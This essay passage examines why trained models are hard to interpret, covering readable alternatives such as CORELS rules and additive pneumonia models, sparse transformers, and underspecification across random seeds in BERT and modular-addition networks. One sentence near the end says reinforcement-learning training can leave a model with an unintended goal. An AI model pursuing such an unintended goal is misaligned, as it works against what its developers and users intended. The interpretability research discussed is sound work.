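A company can supply part of this for almost any learned model. It knows which data it fed in, and it can change one item, run the model again and report the new result. It might find that the model would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two more years. The company only needs to be able to run the model, so even an opaque network can pass this part of the test.

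Such answers can be true and still mislead. Suppose a model approves people only when exactly one of two conditions holds (the XOR function), and a customer meets neither. The company can truthfully tell her that meeting either condition would have led to approval. If she then meets both, the model will refuse her again. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs of changes to test, and someone has to decide which to mention.

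It is less certain that a company could explain the principles that a large network "actually applied". One common method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's predictions for cases close to the customer's. Creel describes how this could give doctors a rationale for diagnoses from a system that offers none. The formula approximates the model's behavior near the customer's case, but the model did not use it to reach the decision. A court might accept the formula as a fair summary of how the data affected the result, or might find that it describes a different procedure from the one applied. The judgment does not discuss neural networks and leaves this question open.

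A short scoring formula does not have this difficulty, and a lender could meet the standard by using one. A lender that prefers a large network would need evidence that its simplified explanation matches what the network does with the customer's data.

The lender cannot avoid the question by claiming trade secrecy. The Court held that a national law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever trade secrets are at stake. A company that wants to protect such information must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. If the model is a large network, the authority may still need someone to explain why the customer was refused, even after it receives all the weights.

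## Whether a general learning algorithm must produce an opaque model

A lender who uses a short scoring formula never has to explain a large network, but the formula has to predict well enough. One argument implies that for many tasks no readable model will, because a general learning algorithm is bound to produce models that nobody can read:

1. A model that is good at a task must contain information about it.
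2. A general learning algorithm contains little information about any one task.
3. So training must put the information into the weights.
4. Nothing in training puts it there in terms that people can read.
5. So the learned model is opaque.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe and none for Go

Much of the support for this argument comes from Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who take a deep learning course understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

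Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by compressibility. So far, people seem to need a compact description of something before they feel they understand it, and some skills have one. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go, and people have long tried to put the game into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good play have a "heavy tail", meaning that after any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

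Image recognition seems to be similar. Researchers have tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not interpret even these smaller networks. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the many facts about the world that don't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A model has to store these facts separately, along with similar facts about thousands of other objects.

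People would understand Go networks much better if programmers had an intermediate language in which they could write a good one directly, without training it. Lillicrap and Kording think that someone may eventually find such a language, or that finding one may be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof of that.

### Short in bits and short enough to read

Go is an odd example of knowledge that comes from a complicated world. AlphaZero learned without human games, so its Go network came entirely from the code, the rules and the random choices made during training. Anyone with the code, the rules, the random seed and enough computers could in principle rebuild every weight, as long as the machines did the arithmetic in the same order. The code, rules and seed would fit into a file far smaller than the network, so the network has a low Kolmogorov complexity. It is hard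 to read because getting from that short file to any particular move takes an enormous amount of calculation. For an image network, the file would also have to include the photographs it was trained on.

Goldblum and colleagues present evidence that networks prefer simple functions, but "simple" in that research means short in bits compared with the data, which helps to reconcile their evidence with Lillicrap and Kording's argument. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training labels from 1,000 classes. At about 10 bits each, the labels take up about 12.8 million bits. A network of 100,000 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up 3.2 million. If it gets most of the labels right, it is a good compression of them, but a person trying to understand it still has 100,000 numbers to interpret.

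A long description can be easy to use. Nobody can compress a large phone book much, but anyone can look up a number in it because each entry makes sense on its own.

A learning algorithm biased towards simple functions may still produce complicated weights. For example, a network could compute OR, a simple function, with a thousand units whose contributions mostly cancel out. Someone reading the weights would have trouble recognising the function.

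### Where the premises are weak

Skill generally requires information about the task, but calculation can replace some of that information. A program given only the rules of tic-tac-toe can play perfectly by checking every possible continuation. This is infeasible in Go, for which Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at around 10^1600, so a good player also needs some stored information about which positions are promising.

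Most learning algorithms contain little information about any one task. A hundred 50-character lines of code hold about 40,000 bits, an eightieth of what the small ImageNet network holds, and none of those bits describe particular objects such as cats. But a general algorithm can also contain a lot of information. DiscoRL's update rule is stored in trained weights, and some recent methods for tabular data use a pretrained network that takes a whole new training set as its input.

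A general learning algorithm can also store information as examples instead of weights. The nearest-neighbour method keeps the training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar ones. People have used it for many kinds of task, and they can always list the examples that led to a prediction. The list is only as informative as the measure of similarity, which someone has to choose.

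The fourth premise, that nothing in training makes the weights readable, is the least secure, because readable structure can appear even though the usual loss does not reward it. That loss measures only errors, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, however tangled one of them is. Yet Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that some of the ordinary units of language models are as good a starting point for tracing a computation as the features that researchers extract with special tools. Readable units are not enough to make a model readable, however, because the weights between them can mislead. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, describes "interference weights", which can strongly connect two parts of a model that are never active together and so appear to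 have a role that they do not have.

People can also change what training measures, for example by adding a penalty for models that are hard to read. The fourth premise is then false, but the learning algorithm may be as general as before.

### Trees small enough to read

A general learning algorithm can produce a readable model, and a small decision tree is one example. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the patient over 65?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A typical tree-learning algorithm tries many questions on the training data, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this for each of the two resulting groups. The same code works on tables of patients, loans or mushrooms. If the developer allows at most three questions in a row, the tree has at most eight end points and fits on an index card.

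A defender of the argument could say, partly correctly, that the size limit makes the algorithm less general. Suppose the task is to tell whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. The rule takes one sentence in English, but a tree has to check every switch on every path, so it needs 2^20 (1,048,576) end points. A tree limited to three questions per path would do no better than chance. Small trees work when a few of the available questions are enough to solve the task. Questions about the columns of a table, such as age or income, are much more useful than questions about single pixels of a photograph, because people chose columns that mean something to them.

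### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that developers often choose opaque models for no good reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". She writes that when data come as tables with meaningful columns, complicated models often do no better than simple ones.

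Rudin compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and of missed cases.

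COMPAS is weak evidence about opaque learned models, because experts designed it by hand and it is secret rather than complicated. Rudin acknowledges this, but adds that standard machine learning methods predict new arrests no better than readable ones. She also describes a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which the organisers asked for a black box with a separate explanation. An additive model that needed no such explanation predicted just as well and won a prize.

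CORELS is a direct counterexample to the fourth premise, because it searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training examples. Finding the best list is much harder than running gradient descent. Even for a fairly small dataset, checking every list could take until the end of the universe. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

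Rudin argues that accurate short models should exist because a limited dataset often allows many different models that are about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. This argument is plausible for noisy data such as arrest records, where no model can predict very well. It gives less reason to expect a readable model for ImageNet, where a short list of rules would probably not be accurate enough to belong to the set.

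Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results, correcting the data and trying again helped much more.

For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A user can follow the sum, but a large network still computes the similarities, and the explanation does not show why two heads got a high score.

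### What a readable model revealed about asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

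Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But hospitals that used a model based on this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home asthmatics who needed intensive care.

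The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as removing that input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received special care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that they could change.

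About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g is a fixed function that converts it to a score. Each f_j is a curve for one input, such as age, and its graph shows how much each value adds to the score. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of inputs and can be drawn as a coloured map. The model had 46 inputs and used 10 pairs, so a doctor could view the whole model in 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many trees. According to a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

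The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can set such a graph to zero or redraw it.

The readable model learned the same misleading pattern as the others. Its readability helped because someone who knew that asthma is dangerous could see the pattern and object. Doctors could easily miss a pattern that doesn't contradict anything they know. Redrawing one graph may also fix only part of the problem, since the model has a separate input for wheezing, which is common in asthma.

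### Readable models on current benchmarks

Replies to Rudin usually accept that a complicated model need not be more accurate, but say that it sometimes is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) takes this view, and *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says it holds when the true pattern is complicated, the data cover a wide range of values, and there are enough data to fit a complicated model. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, Zachary Lipton went further and argued that with enormous datasets researchers could "place faith in empirical success", because insisting on interpretability might stop models from using more features than a person could keep track of. The same article describes an insurance company that preferred a readable model to a more accurate neural network, even though every percentage point mattered to the company.

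In recent comparisons on tabular data, readable models performed slightly worse than the best opaque ones. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. The best version of the Explainable Boosting Machine, which has the same form as the pneumonia model, scored 1,292, and the best neural network scored 1,569. On the usual Elo scale, the network would win about 83% of direct comparisons, but the typical margin was smaller than that win rate suggests. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the Explainable Boosting Machine's and 6.4% lower than the top network's.

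Opaque models have improved since then. In the *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranking, the network that led the earlier table scores 1,558, and TabFM, a network pretrained for tabular data in general, scores 1,883.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. On one, a single decision tree scored 0.787 and XGBoost, which combines many trees, scored 0.815. On another, the scores were 0.448 and 0.638. Logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost on one dataset, but on another it scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974.

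Some models that count as readable are still hard to read. Koike (2026) observes in *BAM* that the graphs for pairs of inputs in models such as the Explainable Boosting Machine can be so irregular that experts can't check them against what they know. When he allowed only one simple shape for each pair, accuracy on six benchmarks stayed close to that of the more complicated models. Readable models can also take more computing time to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones that search for very small models took significantly longer to train.

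The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much from one table of data to another that a developer has to train both a readable and an opaque model to measure it. Rudin proposes that the law require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Language models with almost all weights at zero

Text has no columns like age or income, so a readable language model needs another approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights forced to zero. After each update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which leaves the model less room to spread one concept over many units.

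The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it with every other unit held at its average value. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

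The quotation mark circuit has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the code so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a bracket, and their test confirmed it. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure they had not yet seen is good evidence that they understood the mechanism.

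The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Explaining each circuit by hand took about a day's work. They do not expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

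Later work by Drori (2026), *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, questions whether the circuits show how the full model works. Drori repeated the main results with models trained on simple stories, then gave the search a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the full model to contain one. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The search can apparently switch off enough of a model to create a mechanism that the model never used. Drori attributes this to the search rather than the sparse training.

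Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from". A weight counted as interpretable only if its rule also held on new text. The rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore makes weights more readable, but most nonzero weights still fail the test, and a rule that passes describes when a weight matters without explaining what it does.

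Guide Labs, an AI company, has tried a cheaper approach. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its model Steerling-8B, which has a layer of labelled concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next word y is a sum,

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts do not account for. This resembles the pneumonia model, except that people had chosen that model's inputs, whereas here a large network has to work out which concepts are present. To train it, Guide Labs labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments with a library of over 33,000 concepts.

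Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. This penalty is far smaller than that of weight sparsity, but the concept layer also explains less. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, and a label can be incomplete. A concept labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which a user who saw only the label would miss.

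### The argument that survives

Without the claim that generality itself causes opacity, the argument can be repaired:

1. Some tasks require more facts, or more calculation, than a person can follow.
2. Training that measures only accuracy has no preference for weights that people can read.
3. Few of the weight settings that solve such a task are readable.
4. So training of this kind will probably produce an opaque model for such a task.

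The third step is the hardest to prove, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain only a tiny share of the weights in ordinary models, which supports it.

Generality still contributes to opacity indirectly, because it lets people build a good model without first understanding the task. Someone who writes a Go program by hand needs some idea of what makes a position strong, which others can then read in the code. AlphaZero's designers could build a strong Go program without such an idea. A developer who wants a readable model still has to make that effort, by choosing meaningful inputs, labelling concepts or running a harder search.

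The conclusion is only that opacity is probable, because nobody has shown that a compact account of Go or image recognition is impossible. It also applies only to what people can read in a finished model. Lillicrap and Kording think the architecture, objective and learning rule are more useful to know than the weights, at least for someone who wants to change the system or build another.

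## Why the training recipe does not reveal what was learned

A training recipe is more useful to someone building another network than to someone who has to rely on a finished one. Two runs of the same learning algorithm on the same data can produce models that score equally well on the usual tests but behave differently on inputs those tests don't cover.

### Several solutions with one test score

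*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The two AND perceptrons were a small example, since they disagreed about (1, 0.5) but testing them on the four combinations of 0 and 1 could not have revealed it.

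D'Amour and colleagues also give an example that needs no neural network. In a standard model of epidemics, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, out of a population of N. β is the transmission rate, and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. In the first weeks almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the counts as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, but about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second.

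When D'Amour and colleagues fitted an epidemic model's transmission rate, β, and infectious period, D, by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Doctors' records of how long patients stay infectious would have helped, but more precise infection counts from the same weeks would not.

Many different settings of a deep network's weights can fit the same training data, though much of this freedom is harmless. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Underspecification matters when the possible models give different outputs on inputs that people care about. The data then can't determine which model training will produce. The algorithm's inductive bias makes some solutions much easier to reach than others, and the random seed determines which of the remaining possibilities training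 reaches.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Any two versions with different random values had the same error on ordinary data. Yet the researchers could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one version's error and barely affected the other's.

### Three reasons the outcome is hard to foresee

Stein and Raidl say it is hard to foresee what training will do because training involves feedback and is sensitive to the starting weights and the data.

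Developers draw the starting weights from a random distribution and have to choose its width. Stein and Raidl cite experiments on networks whose units use the hyperbolic tangent, a function that is steep near zero and almost flat for large inputs. When a unit's input falls in the flat part, the gradient is tiny and the weights involved hardly change. Two distributions that differed only in their settings led to test errors up to 12 percentage points apart. Developers have few principled rules for choosing the distribution, so they often do it by trial and error.

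Feedback already occurs in a network of two weights in a row, which outputs w1·w2·x. Suppose it trains on one example with input 1 and label 1. With a squared loss, the gradients are

2(w1·w2 − 1)·w2 for w1, and 2(w1·w2 − 1)·w1 for w2.

Each weight's update depends on the current value of the other. If both start at 0, both gradients are 0 and the weights never change, although the loss is 1. With small steps from (0.1, 0.1), both weights rise to 1, and from (−0.1, −0.1) both fall to −1. This is easy to work out for two weights. For a realistic network, researchers struggle to find a useful formula for the path the weights take during training, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl warn that this approach has the usual weaknesses of statistical research, such as experiments that favour the result the researchers hope for.

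In one case, altering a single training image reversed 16 of 30 predictions. The order of the examples can matter as well. In a 2009 experiment, researchers taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied shapes. How well the network did on new shapes depended on whether it had this easy stage and on when the switch came. Even a complete list of the training data would therefore leave out the order in which the network saw the examples, which can affect the result.

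These cases are mostly about how well or how fast a network learns. To find out whether the same data can produce different mechanisms, researchers have to look inside networks that all do the task perfectly, which is easiest when the task is very small.

### Adding on a clock face

In arithmetic modulo 12, numbers wrap around after 12, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2. Earlier researchers had analyzed a small transformer trained on such sums and described its procedure, now known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and described a second procedure, the Pizza. They reported that networks trained on the same data could learn either procedure, depending on small changes in hyperparameters or starting weights.

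Both procedures begin by placing the numbers around a circle. Modulo 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 5 lies at 150 degrees and 9 at 270. In coordinates, 5 is the point (−0.866, 0.5) and 9 is the point (0, −1).

The Clock adds the angles. 150 + 270 = 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it uses the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum:

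- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.866)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (0.5)(0) + (−0.866)(−1) = 0.866

The point (0.5, 0.866) lies at 60 degrees. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention makes possible.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. The average of (−0.866, 0.5) and (0, −1) is (−0.433, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway from the centre of the circle to its edge. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, so the answer is again 2. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. For 1 + 1, the average is at 30 degrees, opposite 210, and doubling takes both to 60. The name comes from picturing the circle cut into slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

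A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs. Zhong and colleagues note that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and a network's simple units can easily compute absolute values. For 5 + 9, their example calculation gives a direction of about 62.6 degrees instead of 60, which is still closest to the direction for 2.

The two procedures give a possible answer c the following scores, where w is the angle of one step:

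- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the average from the centre, which shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle. The table compares four sums whose answer is 2. The lead is the score for 2 minus the next highest score.

| Sum | Steps between the inputs | Clock's score for 2 | Clock's lead | Pizza's score for 2 | Pizza's lead |
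|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.134 | 1 | 0.134 |
| 6 + 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.866 | 0.116 |
| 5 + 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 4 + 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.134 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the inputs are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 1 and 7, whose sum is 8, so a single Pizza circle cannot distinguish the two sums. The trained networks used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs far apart on one circle could be closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

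"The Clock and the Pizza" gives good evidence that the Pizza formula described a real network. For single circles, the formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%.

To find out what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues added a hyperparameter that mixed normal attention with a constant version that treats all inputs alike. Networks with mostly normal attention tended towards the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention towards the Pizza. In wider networks, the change from Pizza to Clock came at a higher share of normal attention. Some networks seemed to be mixtures of the two, and many were neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks of two to four layers the share was 6–12%. Others arranged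 the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later work.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different

Two papers from 2025 dispute the claim that these networks learned different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

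Each unit in the networks responds to the inputs in waves of a particular frequency, which corresponds to one of the circles. Units that share a frequency narrow the answer to a group of numbers close together on their circle. Different frequencies give different groups, and the correct answer is the number in all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to put the correct answer comfortably ahead of the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed this pattern. On their account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to implement one algorithm, just as two programs may search a road network in the same order but store their lists differently.

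In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the values entering the first layer of units after attention. For a single frequency, both networks produced the same flat disc, the shape formed by averaging pairs of points on a circle. The activity of the "Clock" also faded as the inputs moved apart, which was supposed to distinguish a Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same picture for both designs. The researchers conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

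The claim that small changes produce two unrelated algorithms is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023. But in the original networks, the scores for correct answers still depended far more on the distance between the inputs in the Pizza than in the Clock. The later papers accept that difference but reclassify it as a detail of implementation. Networks can also use different frequencies from one run to the next. Design matters too, because networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed the surface of a doughnut instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' proof also assumes units that respond in simple waves, so it may not cover all the networks that Zhong and colleagues could not classify.

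In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on modular addition and on a problem from physics, multiplying the starting weights by different factors. The networks learned the same features whatever the factor, but in modular addition some stored them much more compactly. With small starting weights and a stronger penalty on large weights, the researchers could set 95% of the weights to zero with a 5% drop in accuracy.

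The task in the Clock dispute has only 3,481 possible inputs, and both the training recipe and the trained weights are public. Specialists still needed more than two years of work on the finished networks to reach the current account of what the networks learned, and nobody had derived that account from the recipe.

### One hundred copies of BERT

All the networks in the modular addition studies gave the right answers, so their differences did no harm. In larger tasks, people can't test every input, and such differences can show up in behaviour. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier.

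The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On an ordinary test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the same words occur will label the pair as an implication. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

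According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the 100 models fell into two groups. One made some use of sentence structure, and the other treated a sentence much like a bag of words. The two groups' weights also lay in separate low-loss regions. A developer who had trained only one model could not have told its group from the ordinary score. Even the best models were not good at the swapped sentences, though, so the recipe biased models towards word overlap while leaving part of the outcome to chance.

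D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in several other fields. The table gives three of their experiments, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Models | What differed | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | Seed | 75.9% (0.1) correct | 19.7% (2.4) on heavily pixelated images |
| 30 larger, pretrained image classifiers | Fine-tuning seed and how the new weights started | 86.2% (0.1) correct | 46.2% (1.9) on images with altered contrast |
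| 100 BERT models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | 96.0–96.5% correct | Correlation of 0.26–0.51 between the models' gender associations and the share of women in each job |

The last row covers a possible side effect more than a skill. Some models relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do, though their accuracy was almost the same.

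D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied within each skin type, but chance could explain most of this variation, and only one skin type showed a difference that looked systematic.

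Small differences between training runs on an ordinary test often don't reflect differences in quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of each of two BERT models on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on new data, because most of the variation came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on new data, so its runs did differ in quality.

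### Ink marks and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails in the intended use. Checking for shared words is one example. D'Amour and colleagues describe another well-documented case, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink was a good clue in the photographs. But it would be absent when doctors used the network to help them make that judgment.

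Underspecification does not explain this failure. The ink may reflect information that the doctors had but the image of the lesion does not contain. If so, the most accurate model has to use the ink, and training with another seed would not change that. The pneumonia patients with asthma were a similar case. D'Amour and colleagues call these structural failures and distinguish them from cases in which the data would allow an equally accurate model without the shortcut.

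The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If the failure is structural, meaning that the data make the shortcut unavoidable, developers need different data, such as photographs taken before anyone has drawn on the skin. If the data allow the shortcut but also allow other solutions, an extra test or a stronger inductive bias may be enough, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that this need not lower the ordinary test score. Retraining with several random seeds helps to distinguish the two cases, because a failure that appears with only some seeds is not structural. A failure that appears in every run is harder to interpret, since it could come from the data or from a bias of the algorithm. In reinforcement learning, training that is compatible with several goals can leave a model with an unintended one.

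### Seeds in current language models

The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models vary less between seeds in some ways. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smallest never did. The models also agreed more reliably on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rarer words that carry more of the meaning.

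Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested models from the Qwen2.5 family. Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they gave a pretrained model new random weights in its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two clusters. One scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The other scored close to 0% because its members had not learned to answer in the required format. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model learned the format from the same mixture.

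The larger model showed the same split when the mixture contained fewer questions. Zhao and colleagues think the split explains some of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models grow. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so even if the chance of success rises gradually with size, their results can go from failure to success in one step.

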